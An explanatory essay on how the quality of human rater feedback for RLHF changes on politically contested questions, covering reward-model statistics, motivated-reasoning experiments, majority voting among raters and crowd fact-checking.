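# Human feedback on politically contested questions: how rater quality changes with the topic, and what AI training can do about it

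## What is rater feedback, and what does it mean for its quality to depend on the topic?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, on people's judgments of which answers are better. These people are called raters, though much of the research literature calls them annotators or labellers, and sometimes a second language model does their job. The same rater may judge answers about knitting, tax returns, gun control and abortion. Some of these subjects divide people by political identity, and a rater who is careful and fair about knitting may not be careful and fair about abortion. If judgments are worse on divisive subjects, the models trained on them may be worse on those subjects too. However, "worse" can mean several things, and on some questions it is hard to define.

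### How a judgment becomes training data

A language model starts by learning to predict the next word in a vast body of text, which does not yet make it an assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives a large raw model's continuation of "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The continuation named George W. Bush, then moved on to the governor of Florida, an online gambling law and plant breeders' rights. To correct this, developers first train the model to imitate good answers to questions. RLHF comes next, in four steps.

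1. The model writes two answers to the same prompt.
2. A rater reads both and picks the better one. The prompt, the two answers and the rater's label make up a preference pair.
3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, on many preference pairs, until it tends to give the higher score to the answer that the rater chose.
4. The language model writes answers to further prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model keeps the process from chasing the score at any cost.

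InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set this pattern, used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for the last step. In that step, the reward model, not raters, scores the answers, on prompts the raters may never have seen. A habit that raters show on a few hundred political prompts can therefore spread to all similar prompts.

The label contains little information. In its early work on Claude, Anthropic let raters mark the strength of a preference on an eight-point scale but, as Lambert notes, reduced the marks to a choice of one answer over the other before training the reward model. That choice does not record the rater's reason, which may be that the answer is true, clear or long. A rater may also reward a confident tone when the answer is wrong, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. Even when the rater does everything right, the chosen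 answer may be incorrect, since both answers may be false and one merely less so.

RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows pretraining. For mathematics and code, developers can often check answers automatically and reward the correct ones. Language models also supply much of the preference data that people once supplied. Lambert reports, though, that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as an advantage over their competitors. Answers to most political prompts can't be checked automatically, so someone has to judge them.

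### The formula behind the reward model

To turn choices into scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and which statisticians have used to rank sports teams from the results of their matches. Each answer gets a number, its reward. The probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

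Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards, and the right-hand side is the logistic function of their difference. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. If A's reward is higher by 1, the probability is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, the probability is 95%. During training, the penalty for each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability the reward model assigned to the rater's choice. When the model assigns 95% to A, the penalty is about 0.05 if the rater chose A and about 3 if the rater chose B. Training adjusts the rewards to minimize the total penalty.

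The formula has no term for the rater, so an answer has the same reward whoever reads it. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) state the assumptions behind this in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. Every answer has a single fixed value, each rater sees that value with some personal bias added, and the biases behave like independent random draws from one comparison to the next. This is reasonable for slips of attention but fits politics badly, because a rater who leans one way on a prompt about gun control will probably lean the same way on the next prompt about it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), another textbook, lists the absence of rater effects among the model's assumptions that often fail in practice. When raters split into two camps, the model still fits a single reward, which can end up as a compromise that reflects neither camp's preferences.

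### Four measures that come apart

The quality of feedback usually means one of four things. Agreement is how often different raters give the same label to the same item. Accuracy is how often a label matches a known correct answer. Partisan bias is a shift in a rater's labels toward answers that fit the rater's own political side. Consistency is whether a rater who sees the same item again, or an equivalent one, gives it the same label.

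Agreement is the cheapest to compute and the one that most dataset papers report. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to choosing among the many agreement statistics, treats high agreement as a sign of clear guidelines and reproducible results. It is not a sign of truth, as a small example shows. Suppose two raters label the same 100 preference pairs, and each picks answer A in 50 of them and answer B in the other 50. They give the same label on 80 pairs. Two people tossing coins would match on about 50, so the raw figure of 80% flatters them. The statistic known as Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

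kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the example, that is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6.

With an answer key, we can also measure the raters' accuracy. On each of the 20 pairs where they split, one rater is right and the other wrong. Their accuracy therefore averages 90% if all 80 shared labels are right and 10% if all 80 are wrong, but kappa is 0.6 in both cases. In a less extreme case, both raters support the same party, and 30 of their 80 shared labels favor a false answer that fits their politics. Their accuracy then averages 60%, and kappa is still 0.6. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) makes a similar argument about raters who work under the same stressful conditions. If stress pushes all their judgments the same way, quality checks based on agreement will not remove the shift. The paper proposes a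 hypothesis and a way to test it, so the stress effect is unproven, but the statistical point holds for any bias that raters share.

Kappa can also make good raters look unreliable when one label is rare. In *BAIT* (2026), a study of wording in news articles that may trigger cognitive biases, two trained annotators looked for appeals to the popularity of an opinion. They gave the same verdict on 45 of 50 articles, but kappa was only 0.23 because such appeals were rare. One annotator found three and the other found four, and two people marking articles at random at those rates would agree 87% of the time. If raters call almost every knitting answer harmless but only half of the abortion answers, the kappas for the two topics will differ partly because the knitting labels are more lopsided. This is less of a problem for preference pairs as long as the developer shuffles which answer comes first,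 because each position then wins about half the time.

Two raters can also be equally accurate but differ in partisan bias. Suppose each judges 100 pairs of answers about disputed facts, and the true answer suits the rater's side in 50 pairs and the opposing side in the other 50. One rater gets 40 right in each half. Another gets 48 right when the truth suits their side and 32 when it doesn't. Both score 80%, but the first rater picked the answer that suits their side 50 times, and the second picked it 66 times. A reward model can average out much of the first rater's error, but 18 of the second rater's 20 errors favor their own side, so they teach the model a slant.

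Researchers can measure a rater's consistency without an answer key or a second rater. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe several ways to do this: show the same item again later, reword it without changing its meaning, or swap the order of the options. In PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, they found a rater who had scored the same exchange three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In that exchange, the user wrote "Hello" and the chatbot offered to help. Scores that far apart are unlikely to reflect a settled preference.

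When raters give different scores to a repeated question, their inconsistency can look like disagreement between raters. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) reports the two separately, using weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that gives partial credit for near misses. On repeated questions, the raters matched their own earlier scores with a weighted kappa of 0.69, and they matched each other with one of 0.59. The 0.59 alone would not show that some of the shortfall probably came from raters who did not repeat their own scores.

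High consistency proves little about the quality of a rater's feedback. A rater who always prefers the answer that favors their own political side is perfectly consistent. Two raters can also each be consistent when one always reads "helpful" as "informative" and the other always reads it as "emotionally supportive". Ghafouri and colleagues concede that repeat tests cannot reveal that difference.

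### Four kinds of question

Which of these measures applies depends on whether the question has a correct answer to check labels against and whether its possible answers divide people by political identity.

| | Neutral | Contested |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Is this dose of a medicine correct? | Who won the 2020 US presidential election? |
| Taste or value | Which of two poems about a goldfish is better? | Should the state execute murderers? |

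Whether a question is contested depends more on people than on the question itself. For most Americans, whether face masks slow the spread of a virus was a dull technical question in 2018. Two years later, their position on it was a sign of their political identity, even though answering the question still required the same kind of evidence.

The table also shows which comparisons are fair. Raters will agree less about the death penalty than about the dose of a medicine, but they also agree less about goldfish poems, which aren't political. To find out whether political division lowers the quality of judgment, a study should compare contested facts with neutral facts of similar difficulty, and contested values with neutral matters of taste. If it compares contested values with neutral facts, both the political division and the kind of question change, so it can't isolate the effect of division.

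### Where "low quality" stops meaning "error"

Low quality means the same thing for a contested fact as for a neutral one. A rater who prefers an answer that names the wrong winner of the election has made a mistake, no matter how many people share it. All four measures apply, and accuracy matters most.

On questions about contested values, however, raters' accuracy can't be computed, because nobody has an answer key that both sides would accept. If one rater prefers the answer that opposes the death penalty and another prefers the answer that defends it, we can't check which of them made a mistake. Even if moral questions have correct answers, as some philosophers hold, the two sides don't agree on what those answers are.

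Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, traces the difficulty to an unanswered question about what raters are for. They may extend the developers' judgment to cases the developers have no time to review. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may act as a representative sample of the public, with some right to decide how a system behaves. Each role needs a different quality check. When OpenAI hired raters for InstructGPT, it counted it against applicants if they agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. A filter like that catches mistakes about medical doses, but on the death penalty it would screen out people who vote differently from the researchers. That makes sense only if raters are there to copy the researchers' opinions. Coyne argues that developers should drop both the answer key and the demand for high agreement if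 raters are there to represent the public.

Raters still make ordinary mistakes on value questions. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, distinguish annotation error, such as a misread instruction or a wrong click, from what they call human label variation, the legitimate differences that remain when everyone has done the task properly. They cite an analysis of two public preference datasets in which raters disagreed on more than 30% of examples, and error alone explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. Much of that disagreement is not political. In one of their examples, two raters split over whether a list of blue cocktail recipes should open with a chatty introduction.

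Raters can also still be judged on consistency. In Shvets (2026), *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, an expert reader annotated three Sumerian myths twice, months apart, and divided the text at much the same places but gave the segments different labels. The inconsistency is clear even though no ground truth exists for such labels. A rater who opposes the death penalty on Monday and supports it on Thursday gives a reward model very little to learn from, whichever view is right.

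On a value question, whether partisan bias is a fault in the feedback depends on the instructions. A rater who picks whichever of two essays on the death penalty matches their politics is reporting honestly if asked which they prefer, but failing to do the task if asked which is better argued. Many real instructions leave this unclear. InstructGPT's raters had to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne observes that a rater could take this to mean judging by company policy, personal conviction or community standards.

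Errors can also come from the makeup of the rater pool. If developers want to know what the public thinks but four-fifths of their raters come from one party, the combined labels can misrepresent public opinion even if every rater is sincere and careful.

Real prompts often mix these kinds of question. Coyne also uses the 2020 election as an example, but asks whether a model should say who won or decline to answer. He would leave that decision to representative public input, even though the underlying fact is clear. If a preference pair contains a correct answer and a polite refusal, a rater who picks the refusal may believe that the answer is false, or may know that it is true and think that a chatbot should stay out of politics. The label is the same whether the rater has made a factual error or taken a position on what chatbots should do.

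## Do people judge the same evidence less accurately when it bears on a political dispute?

Psychologists test this by giving everyone the same numbers and changing only the labels. If people read a table correctly when it describes a skin cream but misread it when it describes a gun law, the difficulty of the arithmetic can't explain the errors. Kahan, Dawson and colleagues reported the best-known version in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, which tested 1,111 US adults online in the spring of 2013. Researchers have run more than ten follow-ups since. The task in these experiments resembled a rater's task on a question of fact, because each participant had to pick which of two answers the evidence supported, though no participant rated a chatbot.

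### One table, four versions

In one version, participants read that medical researchers had given a new cream to some patients with a rash and left others untreated. Two weeks later, the results looked like this:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

People who used the cream were less likely to get better than people who didn't. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020) work through the correct comparison in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*. Of the 298 users, 223 (74.8%) improved, compared with 107 of the 128 untreated patients (83.6%). Kahan's team chose the counts so that two tempting shortcuts, reading along the top row and reading down the first column, give the wrong answer. The 223 users who improved are the biggest number in the table, about three times the number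 of users who got worse (top row) and twice the number of untreated patients who improved (first column), so either shortcut makes the cream seem to work.

A second version kept the counts and swapped the column headings, so that the cream now helped. The other two versions compared cities that had banned people from carrying concealed handguns with cities that hadn't, and the columns counted the cities where crime fell and where it rose. Swapping the headings again reversed the result, so the ban went with less crime in one version, which suits liberal Democrats, and with more crime in the other, which suits conservative Republicans. Each person saw one version. Everyone also took a nine-question test of numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers.

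The task was hard. Overall, 59% of the participants chose the wrong answer, so they would have done better by tossing a coin.

### Three claims from one experiment

The results are the usual evidence for three claims, which need separate tests:

- Accuracy: people read evidence less accurately when the topic is contested.
- Bias: their errors favor the congenial answer.
- Skill: the people who reason best with numbers are the most biased.

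These claims have different consequences for a developer who collects ratings. Lower accuracy alone would add noise to the labels, while bias would slant them. If bias also increases with skill, hiring more capable raters could make the slant worse.

The headline accuracy figures come from the most numerate participants, who got at least seven of the nine test questions right. Kahan and colleagues found that 75% of those given the skin-cream table read it correctly, compared with 57% of those given the gun table. Only about a tenth of the sample scored that high, which leaves about 55 people per topic, so the true difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 35 percentage points.

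The rest of the sample doesn't show the same fall. From the paper's regression coefficients, we can calculate that someone of average numeracy and average politics has about a 33% chance of answering correctly on skin cream and a 40% chance on guns, averaged over the two versions of each topic. The difference may be due to chance. Kahan and colleagues write in their summary that answers became less accurate on guns, but their own model doesn't support that for people of average numeracy.

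The evidence of bias is stronger. Partisans with low numeracy (three test questions right) were 25 percentage points more likely (margin of error ±10 points) to read the gun table correctly when the data favored their side than when it didn't. When the table was about skin cream, the two political sides did about equally well.

A lean toward one answer can also lower accuracy by itself, because it usually lowers accuracy on uncongenial results more than it raises it on congenial ones. Suppose people get a noisy impression of which answer a table supports, the impression is right 75% of the time, and their politics sways them when the impression is weak. If the noise follows a bell curve, a lean strong enough to open a gap of 45 points would make them right about 92% of the time on congenial results and 47% on uncongenial ones, for an average of about 70%. So even a strong lean would explain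 just 5 of the 18 points that the most numerate participants lost on guns. They may also have put less effort into the gun table, or the rest of the drop may be chance.

The researchers estimated a gap of 45 points for highly numerate partisans (seven questions right) and 25 points for less numerate ones. This is weak evidence for the skill claim. The 20-point difference has a margin of error of 16 points, so the data fit anything from a trivial effect of skill to a huge one.

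Being more numerate did not make anyone worse at reading the table. When the correct answer fit their politics, highly numerate conservatives beat less numerate conservatives by 21 points, and highly numerate liberals beat less numerate liberals by 32. When the correct answer went against their politics, these advantages shrank to 3 and 11 points, neither clearly different from zero. "Most biased" here means the widest gap in accuracy between the two conditions, not the lowest accuracy.

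### Why would a good reasoner misread a table?

Motivated reasoning occurs when a person's wish to reach a particular conclusion affects how they handle the evidence. Kahan and colleagues argue for a specific form, identity-protective cognition, in which people handle evidence to protect the beliefs that mark them as members of their group.

Kahan and colleagues argue from incentives. One citizen's opinion about handgun bans has no effect on the crime rate, so being wrong about it does that citizen no harm. But holding an opinion that friends and colleagues think is wrong can lose that person trust, standing and sometimes income. Misreading the evidence can therefore make sense for an individual, even though everyone is worse off when all do it. On this view, people with more reasoning ability will use it to protect their beliefs more effectively. The rival view, which Kahan and colleagues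 call the science comprehension thesis, is that people fight over facts because they understand evidence poorly. If so, the political gap should shrink as numeracy rises.

The proposed explanation is that everyone starts with a shortcut, such as noticing that 223 is the biggest number. If the shortcut leads to a welcome answer, people stop there, however good they are at arithmetic. If it leads to an unwelcome answer, they look harder, and those who can work out the percentages find that the welcome answer is correct. Less numerate people also look harder, but don't discover this.

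Few facts become markers of identity in this way. Americans do not divide by party over whether antibiotics work against bacterial infections, and Kahan and colleagues expect skilled people to use their skill well on such subjects. If they are right, a rater's record on neutral questions is a poor guide to their performance on contested ones. Making raters anonymous probably wouldn't help much, because the gap appeared even though participants' friends could not see their survey answers.

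### Does skill really make the bias worse?

In *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”* (2017), Ballarini and Sloman reported an early failure to replicate Kahan's result. They found motivated reasoning in general but no sign that numerate people did more of it. In emails that the statistician Andrew Gelman posted on his blog as *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), Kahan argued that their sample was too small, and too uniform in numeracy and politics, to test his result. Sloman replied that each participant had done more tasks than Kahan's had, and that the pattern they found was systematic.

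Kahan's argument was stronger. Mark Brandt pointed out in a guest post on Kahan's website that the study began with 66 students, of whom 1% were conservative. Giving each student more tasks measures that student better, but it can't make up for having almost no conservatives. Gelman also thought the study was probably too noisy to reveal much.

The objection doesn't apply to the largest independent test. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, recruited 2,355 Americans from a nationally representative panel. Before starting, they checked with one of the original researchers that the panel would address the earlier complaints about samples. They kept the counts from the original table and assigned each person to one of five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or higher taxes.

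People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the result was congenial to their politics, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 13 points. More numerate people were more accurate by almost the same amount for congenial and uncongenial results. On gun control, Kahan's own topic, the original pattern was reversed. The congenial gap was 19 points among people below the median in numeracy and 2 points among those above it, although that difference could be due to chance. Only taxation showed anything like the original pattern, and that result was not statistically significant either.

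This is strong evidence against the skill claim and good evidence for the bias claim. It doesn't bear on the accuracy claim, because everyone judged a political topic and there was no skin-cream group to show whether they would have done better on a neutral one.

Researchers disagree about how the other replications came out, partly because "motivated numeracy" can mean either that politics affects how people interpret data or that this effect is larger among people with stronger numerical skills. Connor and colleagues tested 746 people, mostly British, on whether stricter immigration rules reduce radicalization. They reported reproducing the motivated numeracy effect because politics affected the answers on immigration, but they also reported that numerical skill did not widen the political gap. Stagnaro and colleagues count the same study as a failed replication.

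Stagnaro's team counts one successful independent replication of the skill effect, six failures and three mixed results. The successful study had Australians read data about climate change. Three years earlier, Connor's team listed four successes, including the Australian study and a repeat by Kahan and Peters themselves with 1,596 people. Stagnaro's team calls Persson and colleagues' *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021) mixed, though other researchers cite it as a failure. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, concluded from the earlier studies that numeracy helps people solve the problem but may have no effect on the bias.

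Small samples can explain some of the failures, but not the one with twice as many people as the original.

### Identity or prior belief?

A congenial gap doesn't prove that people are protecting their identity. Liberals and conservatives also hold different beliefs about what gun laws do, and it is reasonable to weigh new evidence against what you already believe. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, puts it like this:

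odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing this evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose you think the odds are 4 to 1 that handgun bans reduce crime, and a new study's result is twice as likely if bans don't reduce crime as if they do. The likelihood ratio is 1/2, so your odds fall to 2 to 1, and it is still rational to believe that bans work.

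However, participants in the experiments had to say which conclusion the table supported, not what they believed after seeing it. Prior beliefs have no bearing on what the table supports. Someone who answers "What is true?" instead of "What do these data show?" will make an error that looks partisan, perhaps without any wish to protect a group.

For *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2022), Maguire, Persson and colleagues gave Americans tables about masks, lockdowns, vaccine side effects and the drug hydroxychloroquine in late October 2020. For comparison, they added a topic on which the parties had no reason to differ: whether a dry cough is more common in COVID-19 than in flu. When the table showed that it was, 84% of participants read it correctly. When the same counts showed the opposite, 91% got it wrong. Most people presumably believed that COVID-19 causes a dry cough,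 and they reported that belief instead of what the table showed.

Maguire's team compared 1,114 Democrats and Republicans across all the topics and found no significant difference between the parties. On the four political topics, the 880 people analyzed were no more accurate when the result suited their politics, and this was also true of more numerate people. The team concluded that people had relied on prior beliefs out of mental laziness rather than to defend their side.

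I find it hard to make that explanation fit all of their results.

If Republicans expected masks to fail and Democrats expected them to work, answers based on prior belief should have differed by party too. Perhaps the parties' beliefs on these points were closer than the researchers assumed. On vaccines, for example, the researchers expected Democrats to be the skeptics, because Kamala Harris had voiced doubts about a vaccine released by the Trump administration. Numeracy also didn't predict accuracy on the political tables, which is odd for an arithmetic problem and suggests that few participants did the arithmetic. Participants earned a flat $1.70 whether or not they were right. The null result shows that a topic can be politically heated without producing a congenial gap, but it is weak evidence about what causes the gap elsewhere.

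Stagnaro and colleagues tried to separate the effects of political identity and prior belief about the policy by including both in one statistical model. People were 8.1 points more likely to be right when the result suited their political identity, and a further 6 points more likely when it matched their prior belief. Both seem to matter, but how much each contributes is uncertain. A survey measures beliefs imperfectly, so the 8.1 points may include some of the effect of prior belief. But Kahan has argued that the wish to fit in with a group shapes people's prior beliefs. If so, holding those beliefs constant removes part of the effect of identity, and 8.1 is too low.

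Kahan's original data also suggest that prior beliefs affected answers. A participant of average numeracy and average politics was 26 percentage points more likely to read the gun table correctly when the correct answer was that the ban was associated with more crime. Kahan and colleagues hadn't predicted this, and they suggest that many people, whatever their politics, expected the ban to be ineffective. The effect was about as large as that of partisanship among less numerate partisans. In a rater pool, agreement checks would miss this kind of bias because raters from both parties would share it.

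A similar question applies to the mechanism behind the skill claim, which is the subject of a philosophical paper, *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* People who stop early at a welcome answer may be protecting themselves, but people who double-check only surprising results would stop at the same point.

A label that favors the answer that suits the rater's politics teaches a reward model the same slant whether the rater holds a mistaken belief or has a stake in not being convinced. The cause matters more when choosing a remedy, because good sources might correct a mistaken belief but may do little for a rater who has such a stake.

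### How large is the effect?

The four main tests compare as follows.

| Study | People | Contested topics | Accuracy, neutral against contested | Congenial gap | Wider gap among the skilled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahan and colleagues | 1,111 | Handgun ban | 75% against 57%, most numerate only | 25 to 45 points | Yes |
| Connor and colleagues | 746 | Immigration | 45% against 40%, not significant | Small | No |
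| Maguire and colleagues | 880 | Four COVID-19 topics | Not reported | None found | No |
| Stagnaro and colleagues | 2,355 | Five US policy topics | No neutral topic | 9.3 points | No |

The evidence still supports the bias claim, but the effect is smaller than the original experiment suggested. Suppose again that a rater producing training data judges 100 pairs of answers about disputed facts, and that the true answer is the congenial one in half of them. An unbiased rater would pick the congenial answer 50 times. A gap of 9.3 points would raise that to about 55, and a gap of 45 points to about 72.

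The lower figure is the better guide to a typical American, because it comes from a larger sample and covers five topics. Committed partisans may be more biased. Kahan's estimates describe people well to one side of the political scale, not the average participant, which may explain some of the difference. The effect also varies by topic. Gustafsson and colleagues cite a study of refugee policy in which 69.3% of people correctly read results that suited their views and 50.5% correctly read results that didn't, a gap of about 19 points.

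The claim that people judge the same evidence less accurately when it bears on a political dispute has had fewer good tests than its fame suggests. Gustafsson's team write that four follow-up studies replicated lower accuracy on polarized topics, but one of the four is Connor's, where the difference of 5 points could easily have arisen by chance. Connor's participants had also spent ten minutes researching their topic online before they saw the table, so their results may not apply to people who haven't done that research. A modest fall in accuracy is plausible, mainly among people who would otherwise get the answer right, because someone who is already guessing has little accuracy to lose. Raters who have passed a screening test probably have more accuracy to lose than people who are guessing.

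The claim about skill has held up worst. If Stagnaro's results carry over to rating, hiring numerate raters should still improve labels on contested facts, including facts that go against the raters' politics. But it wouldn't make the raters less partisan, because the accuracy gap between results that suited people's politics and results that didn't stayed the same size as numeracy rose.

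## Does averaging many raters remove political error?

A developer who worries about one rater's politics can ask many raters to judge the same pair of answers and go with the majority. This works well against independent errors, such as slips of attention, because some favor one answer and some favor the other. But it doesn't correct a political lean that most of the panel shares, and adding more raters with that lean makes the wrong verdict more certain.

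### The arithmetic of a panel

Suppose a rater choosing between a true and a false answer picks the true one 75% of the time when it fits the rater's politics and 45% of the time when it doesn't. These numbers are hypothetical, and they assume a stronger political bias than most of the evidence supports. The table shows the chance that a majority of raters picks the true answer.

| Raters | All find the truth congenial | All find it uncongenial | Half and half |
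|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 45% | 60% (either side at random) |
| 11 | 97% | 37% | 76% |
| 101 | Over 99% | 16% | 98% |

In the balanced panel, the true answer gets about 60% of votes on average, so with 101 votes it rarely gets less than half. When the true answer is politically unwelcome to every rater, its expected share is 45%, so adding raters makes it more likely to lose.

Now suppose that all the raters belong to one party and that the correct answer favors that party on half of the items. A majority vote of 101 raters is right on nearly all of those items and on 16% of the others, or about 58% overall. A single rater would be right on 60%, so the developer would be paying for 100 extra labels per item and getting slightly lower accuracy.

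Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result, is the usual reason for expecting crowds to do well. *Jury theorems* sets out its two assumptions: each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and whether one voter is right is independent of whether the others are. The one-party panel breaks the second assumption, though comparing two raters would barely reveal it. Each rater is wrong 40% of the time overall. If one rater gets an item wrong, the truth on that item was probably uncongenial, so the chance that the next rater is also wrong rises, but only to 46%. If errors were fully independent, 101 raters who are each right 60% of the time would reach the right verdict on 98% of items. The small dependence between raters lowers the panel's accuracy by about 40 points.

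A panel can do better than chance without being evenly split. *Voting in Search of the Public Good* describes versions of the theorem in which voters' average accuracy only has to be a little above chance, provided people vote on their own judgment and not as a bloc. In the example, the average passes 50% once more than a sixth of the panel finds the truth congenial. But when only 20 of the 101 raters do, the majority is right just 58% of the time.

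How well a majority vote works depends heavily on the size of the lean. With a gap of 9.3 points, as in the largest of the table-reading experiments, raters might be right 70% of the time when the truth suits their politics and about 61% of the time when it doesn't. A majority vote among 101 raters from one party would then be right about 99% of the time even when the truth doesn't suit them. A developer who keeps the share of votes instead of the winner would still see the slant, because the true answer would get 70% of the votes in one case and about 61% in the other.

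Balancing the parties also doesn't fix errors that both parties make. If Democrats and Republicans are each right only 45% of the time on some question, a balanced panel of 101 will get it right 16% of the time, the same as the one-sided panel.

### Lay crowds against professional fact-checkers

Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, tested balanced crowds on 207 real news articles. The articles came from a larger set that Facebook provided, which its algorithms had picked out for reasons such as covering civic or health topics, seeming likely to mislead, or spreading widely.

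In February 2020, the researchers recruited 1,128 Americans from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person rated 20 of the articles, chosen at random. They saw only the headline and opening sentence, and half also saw the publisher's web domain. They spent about 36 seconds on each article and answered seven questions about its accuracy and reliability, which the researchers averaged into one score. Three professional fact-checkers read all 207 articles in full and researched the claims. The researchers then simulated crowds of different sizes by drawing equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans from the raters.

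The professionals' scores correlated with each other at 0.62 on average, where 1 would mean perfect agreement about which articles were more accurate and 0 no relationship. All three gave the same verdict (true, misleading, false or unsure) on only 49% of articles. The average score from eight lay raters who knew the publisher correlated at 0.58 with the professionals' average, which was not statistically distinguishable from 0.62. With 22 lay raters, the correlation was 0.66.

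This comparison slightly overstates how well the crowd did. The crowd's 0.66 is its correlation with the average of three professionals, which is steadier than any one professional's scores, while 0.62 is the correlation between individual professionals. If the three professionals' scores varied equally, the crowd would correlate at about 0.57 with a typical one of them, so it was close to professional level but probably not above it.

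The professionals agreed with each other less about politics. Their scores correlated at 0.56 on the 109 political articles and 0.69 on the 98 others. The crowd agreed with the professionals about equally well on both kinds of article, so it did better on politics relative to how well the professionals agreed with each other. This is some evidence that the quality of expert judgment depends on the topic, but nobody matched the two sets of articles for difficulty, so the political ones may have been harder to check.

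Allen and colleagues also compared crowds of 26 raters of different political makeup. All-Democrat crowds agreed with the professionals significantly more than all-Republican crowds did, but they did not significantly outperform balanced crowds. Picking raters with more political knowledge, or a stronger habit of analytic thinking, didn't significantly improve crowds of 26, but it roughly halved the number of raters needed to match the level of agreement among the professionals.

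So not all real one-party crowds failed like the hypothetical one. Their lean may have been too weak to push accuracy below half on most articles. The scoring may also have hidden some failures, because a crowd can rank most of the 207 articles sensibly while misjudging the few that offend its side. And if the professionals leaned toward the Democrats, some Democratic errors would have counted as correct answers. That probably doesn't fully explain the party difference, since Republicans also agreed less with the professionals about nonpolitical articles. The sample didn't represent either party's voters, so the difference may not hold for Republicans in general.

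Crowds that rank articles well can still misclassify many of them. Allen and colleagues' crowds of 26 sorted articles into true and not true correctly about 83% of the time when the professionals had been unanimous and 74% when they had not. Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021) reached a much more negative conclusion in *Moderating with the Mob*: ordinary users could not identify false news in real time as well as professionals could. According to CSMaP's *New Study*, a summary from the New York University center behind the experiment, machine learning models built on the users' judgments also failed.

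Timing may explain part of the conflict, since Allen and colleagues had warned that their results might not hold while the facts of a story were still changing. A later review, *Crowds Can Effectively Identify Misinformation at Scale*, found that the judgments of crowds and fact-checkers correlated strongly across many study designs and groups of participants. The evidence for using crowds to rank articles by accuracy is stronger than the evidence for treating their verdict on a breaking story as correct.

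Allen's raters worked alone, which kept their judgments independent but stopped them from sharing what they knew. Juncosa, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation*, had 432 Democrats and Republicans write a note giving context for a political post, then revise it with a partner over chat. Experts found the joint notes more helpful than the individual ones. On posts by Republicans, mixed pairs improved their notes more than all-Republican pairs did, but on posts by Democrats the makeup of the pair made no difference. When partners knew each other's party, working together helped less, and some pairs wrote slightly worse notes together than alone. The experiment measured how well people explain a judgment, so we can't tell from it whether mixed pairs would also pick the true answer more often.

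### When raters choose what to rate

In Allen's study, the researchers decided who rated what, but volunteers choose for themselves on Birdwatch, which Twitter launched in January 2021 and later renamed Community Notes. Volunteers write notes on posts they think are misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. The platform, now called X, shows a note only when raters who usually disagree both find it helpful.

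*From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of Community Notes' first four years, reports that volunteers tend to judge political opponents' posts negatively and to rate opponents' notes as unhelpful. It reports much less ideological bias on nonpolitical posts.

Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, show how much the topic matters. They used 213 million ratings to estimate where each note falls on a line between two camps of raters, which correspond roughly to left and right. A note at 0 divides the camps least.

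| Topic of the note | Average distance from 0 | Share of notes X displayed |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 0.27 | 27.2% |
| AI and technology | 0.28 | 21.7% |
| COVID-19 and vaccines | 0.44 | 9.0% |
| Elections | 0.50 | 7.4% |
| Immigration | 0.53 | 6.7% |

By this measure, notes on immigration were about twice as divisive as notes on scams. The numbers measure disagreement, though, not accuracy.

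Martel, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing Partisan Motives to Combat Misinformation*, looked at accuracy directly. They studied flags, meaning notes that called a post misleading, from the first five months of Birdwatch. Two professional fact-checkers judged 461 of the flagged posts. In this sample, 79.4% of the notes agreed with the professionals. The researchers also worked out which party each post favored and which side each volunteer was on:

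| | Professionals: misleading | Professionals: not misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Post favors the other side | 67.1% of flags | 16.2% |
| Post favors the volunteer's own side | 11.8% | 4.8% |

Volunteers placed 83% of their flags on posts that favored the other side. Those flags were right 81% of the time, compared with 71% for flags on posts that favored their own side. Partisanship strongly affected which posts people flagged, but it did not make their flags on opponents' posts less accurate. Still, about three-quarters of the mistaken flags were on posts that favored the other side, because most flags were.

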